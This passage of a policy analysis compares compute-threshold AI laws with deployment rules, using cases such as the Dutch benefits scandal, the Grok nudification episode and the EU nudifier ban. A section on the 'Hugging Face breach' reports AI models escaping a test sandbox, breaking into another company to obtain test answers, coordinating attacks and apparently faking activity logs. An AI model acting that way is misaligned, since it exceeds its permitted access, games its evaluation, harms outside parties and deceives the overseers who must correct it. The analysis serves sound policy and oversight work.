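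Allmendinger and colleagues found no named AI provider or deployer in 1,706 of the 3,828 cases of malicious use, so the share involving models above a compute threshold is very uncertain. Even if investigators traced the model in the other 2,122 cases and found that half were above the threshold, the share for all 3,828 could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if none of the untraced models were above it, to 72 per cent, if all were. A random sample of about 400 incidents would be enough to estimate the share to within 5 percentage points, but only if investigators could identify the model in nearly every one.

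### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays benefits, began using a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. The model was trained on past applications, and officials checked the highest-scoring new ones by hand. They could see that the model had flagged a family but not why. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

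The checks often led to severe penalties. The authority could stop a family's payments while it investigated, and it reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing signature. Many parents owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

The authority has not published the model's training compute, but a generous guess is enough. Suppose the model made 1,000 passes over a million past applications, each with 100 items of data, and needed ten operations per item:

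1,000 × 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^12 operations

A laptop can do 10^12 floating-point operations in under a minute. That is a ten-trillionth of the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 and a hundred-billionth of its lower threshold of 10^23.

| Rule | Would it have covered the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute thresholds | No | Too little compute, and not a general-purpose model |
| Thresholds in California, New York and Illinois | No | Not a foundation model |
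| Data protection law | Yes, but late | The regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021, after the damage |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | Yes, once they apply | They cover systems that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits |

Compensation has cost the Dutch state billions of euros. But the affair would not meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk even without the compute threshold, because the harm built up over thousands of separate decisions.

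The EU's high-risk rules would have addressed some of the model's faults. They require developers to check training data for bias and design systems that people can properly oversee, and they require public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using a system. They would not have changed the repayment rule, which came from Dutch benefits law as officials and courts interpreted it until 2019. Investigators also singled out families without the model, by pursuing whole childcare agencies they suspected of fraud. Nobody has established how many of the 40,000 parents the model picked out, so the harm from AI cannot be measured precisely even in this well-documented case.

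### How the records distort the picture

Mengesha and colleagues compare the process of getting a harm into a database to a funnel. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. Differences in pass rates multiply across the stages. If 70 per cent of robotaxi crashes passed each of the six stages, about 12 per cent would end up in the database. If 40 per cent of unfair credit refusals passed each stage, only 0.4 per cent would, a share about 29 times smaller.

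This bias matters for the argument over thresholds because the record probably understates harm from predictive systems. A shocking answer from a famous chatbot spreads quickly, while someone turned down by a scoring system may never learn that the system exists. The record may also understate chatbots' slower effects on their users, since slow and private harms are easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes that its 1,331 incidents involving children favour sudden events that lead to legal action or make good news stories.

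Geography also skews the incident data. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries accounted for 60 per cent of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, and that the AIID relied mainly on American and European newspapers. Yet about two thirds of the people who use generative AI live in the Global South. The number of incidents recorded in a country also depends on whether anyone searches for them. Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos in Kosovo and searched the local press for earlier ones. As a result, 14 of the 25 entries on political influence in the table above come from Kosovo, which has under two million people.

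Rising totals are just as hard to interpret, because more harm, more AI use, more press interest or more editorial work would each produce them. Booth (2026) reported in *Time* that AIID incidents grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. The database added 108 entries in the three months to January 2026, according to Atherton, and 148 in the three months to July. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

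Mengesha and colleagues distinguish how much people use chatbots from how often the chatbots respond dangerously. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
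| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 |

Total harm rose even though the average conversation became safer. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, but they suggest that a few entries can represent millions of conversations, most of which would never be reported in the news. The same method failed for cyberattacks and deepfake scams because attackers don't report their attempts.

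Entries can also represent very different numbers of victims. One AIID entry concerns a deepfake of Ireland's prime minister promoting an investment scheme, and another concerns a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least $28 million. Each counts as one entry in the total. If the other 26 fraud entries in a three-month batch had ten victims each, a case like the Taiwanese one would account for 99 per cent of the victims.

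Records of reported harm don't include an AI catastrophe, which would be the largest entry, because none has happened. As the earlier expected-harm example showed, a few years without a catastrophe barely change the odds of one.

### What each side can fairly infer

People who favour deployment rules can point to a large body of harm that compute thresholds don't address, including the Dutch case and most of the entries on facial recognition, robots and pricing. Rules based on use would cover more of the reported incidents. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, from before the EU banned nudification apps, put 35 per cent of incidents in the EU's high-risk category and 3 per cent in its prohibited one, leaving more than half outside both. These shares are approximate, because EU risk level was the hardest label for language models to assign.

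At least eight of the 11 recent chatbot entries involve ChatGPT, and many concern deaths or serious violence, so the record does not support the stronger claim that frontier models cause little of today's harm. Most of the entries are still allegations, and a popular product will appear often even if it is no more dangerous than its rivals. But one company makes ChatGPT and could change the model for everyone. A duty on developers could therefore help, though current US thresholds are aimed at mass casualties rather than harms such as one user's suicide.

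Supporters of thresholds can also cite the agent cases as direct evidence that frontier systems sometimes get around limits their developers set, and that a developer may take months to notice. The cases are a good reason to require monitoring and incident reports, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophe because none of the published ones came close to mass harm. The 19 OpenAI cases cluster in May and June, which could reflect a worse model, more agent runs or a more thorough search of those months' logs.

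## What compute-threshold laws have caught and missed

By mid-2025 the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covered 33 models from 12 developers, while only a few models had exceeded the American threshold of 10^26. The laws have made large developers publish safety commitments that outsiders can check. They did not require a report on the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another company. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below the American threshold. Legislators in California and Washington have proposed several changes, but each addresses only some of the ways a threshold can miss a harm.

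### How many models the thresholds cover

When President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) put the totals at two public models above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) still reported only a few above the higher threshold.

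Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no model had reached 10^26 and that this threshold was several orders of magnitude beyond current training runs. That was out of date by the time California passed its law. Brookings' estimate that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, is more useful.

Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028 (90 per cent interval), with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the interval is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. They expect the total computing power available for AI to grow about fourfold each year. They assume that 40 per cent of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes in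 the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one used about 90 per cent of all training compute, and models trained with 10 to 100 times less than the largest used about 9 per cent. Each model in the second group also needed about a tenth as much compute, so the two groups contained similar numbers of models. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would therefore cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year at the median. A fixed threshold covers more models each year because the largest runs move further above it.

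There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for late 2026, so the forecast can be checked only roughly. If the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grew at a constant percentage rate from 30 in April 2025 to the forecast for 2028, it would have been about 32 in June 2025, close to Epoch AI's count of 33. By December 2026 it would be about 64, or between 52 and 84 using the ends of the forecast's interval. Two months of agreement is a weak test, and any count made now would also rely on estimates of training compute.

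The forecast for 10^26, about ten models above the threshold by December 2026 under the same calculation, looks more doubtful because flagship models' training compute has not grown steadily. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year. If developers keep getting better results from smaller runs, fewer models will pass 10^26 than forecast.

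None of these totals is a count of models with legal duties. Kumar and Manning include models that nobody offers in Europe and models released before the EU's duties began in August 2025. Their data also miss many smaller models because they contain only "notable" ones, for example those that cost over $1 million to train or have more than a million monthly users.

### What the covered companies have had to show

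The California law and its copies in New York and Illinois use an approach that Ziosi (2026) calls "trust but verify" in a report of the same name, written with a Carnegie Endowment team led by Scott Singer. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. This is meant to produce information that later laws can use.

Checks on compliance have barely begun. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by not publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, for its newest models, as it had committed to do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation is not a regulator's finding, but the group could make it only because OpenAI had published commitments to compare with its conduct.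 A month earlier Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, had said at a hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and placed the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network, and reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems, using stolen credentials among other methods.

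Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board the models were using to communicate, and some 700 joined the attack.

California's law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. "Threshold" is ambiguous here because the law has two tests for reporting. The developer must have trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, and the event must be a "critical safety incident", which the law defines separately.

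The event did not have to be reported because it did not meet the law's definition of an incident. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", a statement about kinds of incident rather than model size. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by working through the definition, and treats both models as frontier models throughout. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so one or both may also have been below 10^26, but the definition made it unnecessary to find out.

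The three states share a definition with four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm: theft of or tampering with the model's parameters that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, or a catastrophe of the kind the law describes. The breach was a loss of control in any ordinary sense, but nobody was hurt. That leaves the fourth category, which covers models that deceive their developer and has three conditions.

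| Condition | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Arguable in July, and more likely after investigators reported faked activity logs |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour | Probably, since OpenAI was testing hacking inside a closed environment |
| The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Doubtful, since the financial damage was limited and nobody was injured |

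KQED therefore slightly overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes tests like OpenAI's. The law excludes only evaluations meant to produce the deceptive behaviour in question. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any gain in ability increases the possible consequences of a model's actions, so a single break-in is weak evidence that a mass-casualty event has become more likely.

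The evidence of faked logs comes from an investigation that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published in late August, after the hearing. In July, Arnold and Llerena had objected that the law doesn't require a developer to report anything until it knows whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk had risen, even though reports are supposed to help officials find that out.

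What the public knows about the breach therefore depends largely on what OpenAI chose to release. The outside investigators could review only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has since opened an investigation, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that he has demanded records.

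Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins soon afterwards, and California's law did not cover those either. Other companies may have had such incidents without disclosing them. KQED points out that California law does require hacked companies to disclose ordinary data breaches.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes its predecessor, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The law he later signed kept that focus but dropped the audits. His objection only partly fits the Hugging Face case, because the danger came from the kind of model the law was written for, and a regulator watching such models closely might have learned of the irregular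 behaviour in May.

### A leading developer below the threshold

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Those are not frontier models under any of the three states' laws. Anthropic still has company-level duties if it has trained any model above the threshold, but the requirements to issue a transparency report with a release and to report incidents apply only to frontier models.

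A wider definition of an incident would therefore not be enough. Even if California had required a report of every break-in at another company's systems, Anthropic would have had no duty to report one carried out by a Claude model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP, because the model would have been below the law's compute threshold. The Hugging Face case and McCandlish's statement each show a gap in the law, and either gap can leave an incident unreported.

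Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models whatever the law requires. But if one leading company can build strong models with less than 10^26 operations of training compute, so can a competitor that prefers to publish nothing. Legislators chose that threshold to single out the few most capable systems, and it no longer does so reliably.

The claim that most models fall below the threshold could be true even if a few exceed it, and those few could include the most dangerous. Outsiders cannot verify the claim from public information. The result may also depend on how a developer builds its models. If it distils smaller models from one very large one, only the large one may count as a frontier model.

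The EU's threshold probably covers most of the same models. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already at about three times that threshold in early 2025, and Anthropic's later models are unlikely to have used less than a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute.

### Should the American threshold be 10^25?

A lower threshold would close much of this gap, and by late 2026 some American proposals had adopted one. The best-known critic of a lower threshold is David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he spoke out against it on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation on AI safety.

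Sacks argued that leading models take around 10^27 FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10^25 would be about 100 times too low for rules aimed at them. It would also cover smaller firms and independent developers, who would have to pay for the same risk assessments as large companies. Large companies could absorb the expense, so the rules would protect them from competition.

Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller training runs. At the prices that Heim and Koessler estimated for 2024, and assuming the cost of computing halves every two years, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would now cost about $3.5 million and one of 10^27 about $350 million. If the duties cost every covered developer $1 million a year, a year's duties would add 29 per cent to the cost of the small run and 0.3 per cent to the cost of the large one. Staff and failed experiments make the real budgets larger, but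 the duties would still add proportionally more to the smaller one.

Others have said the same about OpenAI. In August it asked California to strengthen the law it had once lobbied against. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a technology executive, who noted that smaller competitors might lack the resources to absorb the cost of stricter rules. Anthropic is also a large company and would find compliance easier than a start-up would.

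McCandlish's statement undermines Sacks's other premise. If most Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, then 10^27 is not typical of leading models, and a threshold of 10^25 is within a factor of ten of many of them. Lowering a threshold a hundredfold also doesn't cover a hundred times as many models. In Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 roughly doubles the number covered, from a median of 81 to 165. The true increase would be somewhat larger, because their data miss more of the smaller models.

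A revenue test resolves most of the cost objection. California already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue. A bill could lower the compute threshold and keep that test, leaving the small developers Sacks worries about with light duties or none. Whether his objection holds therefore depends more on the revenue test than on the compute figure.

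The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the present limits for a different reason. It argues that researchers do not yet agree on standards for dangerous behaviour, so a narrow law that produces information is a better start than a broad one based on guesses. The case for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations is weak, however, because a law can collect little information about leading models it does not cover.

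A threshold of 10^25 operations would also miss some developers who catch up, since Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were both trained with less compute than that. It would bring in models like Claude but leave out the cheaper ones that reach the same level some months later.

### California's proposed repairs

On 18 November 2026 Newsom's administration published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report advised on by four outside experts, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state, rather than each company, set baseline safety standards for all AI developers. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds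 of incident and have a tested way to shut a model down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency, which is the "kill switch" in the headline of LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

The report also recommends a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will then work with the legislature on the recommendations, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

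Two bills followed on 7 December. AB 1, from Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite the existing law. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who supports the bill, it would set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, place outside evaluators inside the companies, strengthen enforcement and create emergency shutdown powers. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power a company may spend on AI research, set a minimum for spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research.

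AB 1 keeps a compute threshold, so it is narrower than the report's promise of standards for "all" developers. On Mowshowitz's reading of the bill, a company that trains a model with 5×10^24 FLOP would have no more duties than it has today. Extending the standards to everyone would improve coverage, but Sacks's point about fixed costs would then apply much more strongly, because a revenue test would defeat the purpose.

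Wider incident reporting is the least burdensome of these repairs. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose a safety or security failure, even if nobody was harmed. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice during an emergency and a full account later, and report lesser events in periodic batches. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have the power to investigate and to revise the list of reportable incidents, because events that are surprising now may soon become routine.

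OpenAI's proposal is narrower. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that OpenAI wants California's law to cover models still in training or testing, and to make developers watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. That describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, but it would miss, for example, a model that sabotaged its own developer's research without touching anyone else's systems.

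### Triggers based on ability or on the company

Legislators could replace the threshold instead of moving it. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to define frontier models by the abilities relevant to the risks in question and to keep that definition up to date. California's expert report of June 2025 had made a similar suggestion. As Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* summarises it, a smaller model that helps people design malware would attract scrutiny, while a larger one that a business uses only for analytics might not.

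The Center points to the EU's AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. This relative test keeps the category small but, like a threshold that rises with the frontier, lets dangerous models drop out once better ones appear. A fixed test, such as whether a model can complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would still cover later models that can do so, however little compute their training took.

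Such tests are affordable for hacking. AISI paid $85 per attempt to run Claude Opus 4.6, so fifty attempts would cost $4,250. The larger expense is the staff who design the tests and keep developers from training on them. Biological risks are much harder to test, since even the large laboratory trial with novices produced unclear results.

Timing is a more serious problem, because the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. Under a rule that applied only after a model had shown a dangerous ability, OpenAI would have had no duties when its models escaped. A compute threshold can apply before training starts, so a law could use compute or the developer's past models to decide who must take precautions during training and testing, and use measured ability to decide what happens afterwards.

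The other alternative is to regulate the company. California does this in part through its revenue test. However, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the California and New York laws bind only developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have put duties on auditors and firms that supply computing power. Under a full company-based rule, a developer above some level of revenue or research spending would have duties for every model it trains, including unreleased ones. The rule would cover the Claude models below 10^26 operations, and nobody would need to work out the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol.

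Such a rule would be simple to apply, since regulators can check a company's accounts more easily than its training runs. But it would cover some harmless products of big companies and miss a small developer that cheaply distilled a dangerous model. SB 27 is a rule of this kind, because its limits depend on how a company divides its total computing power, regardless of the size of any one model.

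The table sets the proposals against the three ways in which a threshold can miss a harm.

| Proposal | Model was always below the threshold | Model is covered, but the duties leave out the harm | Ability spreads to cheaper models below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 (AB 1) | Helps for models between 10^25 and 10^26 | No effect | Helps for a while, but Kimi K2.5 was already below it |
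| Wider incident reporting | No effect | Helps, and would have covered the Hugging Face breach | No effect |
| Outside evaluators and shutdown powers | No effect | Helps with dangers inside the company | No effect |
| Standards for all AI developers | Helps, if "developer" is defined broadly | Depends on the standards | Helps where the state can enforce them |
| Fixed capability test | Helps for models that someone tests | No effect by itself | Helps most here |
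| Company-based rule | Helps for large companies' smaller models | No effect by itself | Helps only if the later developer is large too |

A capability test is the only entry that directly targets the spread of dangerous abilities, but open-weight models limit what even that can achieve. Wiener told Mission Local that countless such models are already free to download, many from overseas. If a test showed that one of them could carry out attacks unaided, regulators could restrict companies that host or sell access to it, but they could not recall the copies. The finding would still be useful as a warning to organisations that might be attacked.

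### Bills in Congress

No federal frontier law exists, and the pending proposals differ on what triggers coverage and what duties follow. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, would adopt California's 10^26 threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside the federal definition as well. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues report that it would set a minimum standard that state laws could exceed.

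A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. This liability does not depend on anyone deciding in advance which incidents are worth reporting. Hugging Face could have sought compensation for the break-in if the bill had covered the models involved, whether or not the break-in pointed to a coming catastrophe. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

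## How rules on deployment have worked

Deployment rules depend on what people use an AI system for, who uses it or how many people it reaches, so they can cover predictive systems and small models that no compute threshold would. They have worked poorly so far, mainly because few people enforce them. On the first day of the EU's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, nine of the ten most popular sites were still online. New York City's law on hiring software has produced few of the audits it requires, and the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk uses until December 2027. Regulators have gotten results faster when they could pressure one large company than when they faced many small ones.

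### What triggers a deployment rule

Some rules ban a use outright, regardless of how much compute went into training the system. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out Article 5 of the EU's AI Act with its latest changes. The article prohibits software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

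Other rules allow a use but attach duties to it, as the AI Act does for uses it classes as "high-risk". The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the main high-risk areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. A program that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the same program would not be if it ranked restaurants.

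A third group of rules protects particular users. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Since 2 August 2026, a broader but less demanding EU rule has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

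Rules can also depend on how many users a product has. The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties, including paying for outside audits, on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Under the AI Act, when the Commission considers whether to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, it presumes that the model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But companies can download an open-weight model without registering, so this test could miss much of such a model's use.

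| Trigger | Example | Who has duties | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | EU ban on nudification | Providers and professional users | Private use at home |
| High-risk use | Hiring or benefits software in the EU | Developers and the organisations that use it | Harmful uses that are not on the list |
| Type of user | California's companion chatbot law | Chatbot operators | Children whose age the operator doesn't know |
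| Reach | The 45 million users in the Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | Many small services |

### Nudification and the compute it needs

Nudification software turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic naked picture. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes services that require only an email address and provide the first few pictures for free. They are so easy that even children can use them.

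The models behind such tools can be small. Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose parameters anyone has been able to download since 2022, took about 150,000 hours to train on Nvidia A100 chips, according to its developers. Each chip can perform at most about 3.1×10^14 operations per second:

150,000 × 3,600 × (3.1 × 10^14) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The true figure is lower because chips rarely run at full speed. Even this upper limit is a sixtieth of the EU's upper threshold and a six-hundredth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

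Adapting such a model takes far less computation. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of particular people, almost all of them women. A user could make a new variant from about 20 pictures in 15 minutes on a good home computer. On a graphics card that performs 10^14 operations per second, that is about 10^17 operations, a hundred-millionth of the EU's upper threshold. The user would need several hundred thousand times more computation to count as a provider under the Commission's one-third rule for modified models.

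### The Grok episode

The best-known case nevertheless involved a large developer. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited the feature to paying customers and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

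xAI, which made Grok and owned X at the time, had already trained a model above California's threshold, and the state's frontier law took effect in the middle of the episode. But the images fell outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The size of the image model, which xAI had not published, made no difference.

The EU could apply its reach-based rules immediately. X has well over 45 million users in the EU, so the Commission was able to open a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Public anger over the images also led legislators to write a ban. According to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), they agreed on it in the spring as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act.

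### What the EU ban prohibits

Since 2 December 2026 it has been illegal in the EU to offer an AI system whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers video and audio, and a parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. It is also illegal to offer a general image generator if users can predictably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes and the provider has failed to take reasonable precautions. A user breaks the ban only by setting out to make the prohibited material.

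*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains what the legislators count as a precaution. Developers can remove intimate images from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and outputs, and act on reports of misuse. If a system is meant to produce intimate images, its provider also needs a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown.

The ban would not have covered all of Grok's pictures. It applies only when intimate parts are visible or the person appears in a sexually explicit act, and the recitals exclude partly nude images that show neither. The estimate of 3 million included pictures of people in underwear and swimwear. Many of those pictures were humiliating but would still be legal under the AI Act, although other laws might apply.

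The European Commission supervises AI built into very large platforms and AI that companies build on their own general-purpose models, so it would handle a new case against Grok. National authorities supervise small sites that run someone else's model.

The maximum fine under the Act is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A site with a turnover of €1 million a year therefore risks a fine of at most €70,000, which it might treat as a business expense. An order to withdraw the service matters more than the fine against such a site, if anyone can enforce it.

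### Models that people run at home

The text of the AI Act does not support the claim in Alexandersson's (2026) Swedish blog post, *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, that the ban also makes it illegal for private individuals to create such images. The Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties of users. Someone who uses AI on a home computer to undress a colleague in a photograph therefore doesn't break the Act, though according to the recitals criminal law may apply. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, but it doesn't cover pictures that the maker keeps private.

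The ban can apply to people who supply the tools. Open-source systems are normally exempt from the AI Act, but not from Article 5. Köver explains that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes liable for the result as if it were a new system. Unlike the Commission's one-third rule for general-purpose models, this liability doesn't depend on how much compute the modification took.

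It is less clear whether the ban applies to someone who publishes only a file of parameters, because the ban covers AI systems and the file may not count as one until someone adds the software that runs it. Alexandersson raises the same doubt about small add-on files that change what a model can draw. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch has warned that making developers of open models liable for every possible misuse would discourage research and leave the market to a few large companies.

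Rules on hosted services have the same limit. Ansari reviewed 20 methods for monitoring or controlling AI in use, and 15 of them rely on technology that large commercial providers already use. But none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards inside it. Controls outside the model, such as closing a user's account, can survive fine-tuning, but someone running a model on a home computer doesn't need an account.

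Even so, the ban could prevent a lot of harm. Running an image model at home requires a suitable graphics card and some technical skill, and a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may have neither. Closing the easy-to-use websites and apps would probably stop many casual users, though not determined ones.

### The first day of the ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December, in a test by Indicator, a publication about digital deception. In October, the ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU and more than 38 million worldwide. At least two sent users' photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight model family.

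Indicator also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Most sites appeared to rely on a tick-box or pop-up where users confirm they have consent, which is unlikely to count as reliable proof. However, the test does not show that the sites broke the law, because the person in the picture did not exist. Indicator avoided real photographs for ethical reasons and suggests that regulators let testers use donated ones.

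One day is too short to judge the ban, and its first effects may come through larger companies. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of such apps. These companies have duties under the Digital Services Act because of their size, but the nudification sites are far too small to have the same duties. Even if every October visit from the EU had come from a different person, all ten sites together would have had a seventh of the 45 million users at which those duties apply.

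According to Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, this mismatch is a main reason why EU rules have failed to stop sexual deepfakes. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, associated with such material. But only eight of the 50 were in manipulated pictures that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their portrait or biography. Most of the remaining cases were search results or records of sites that had closed.

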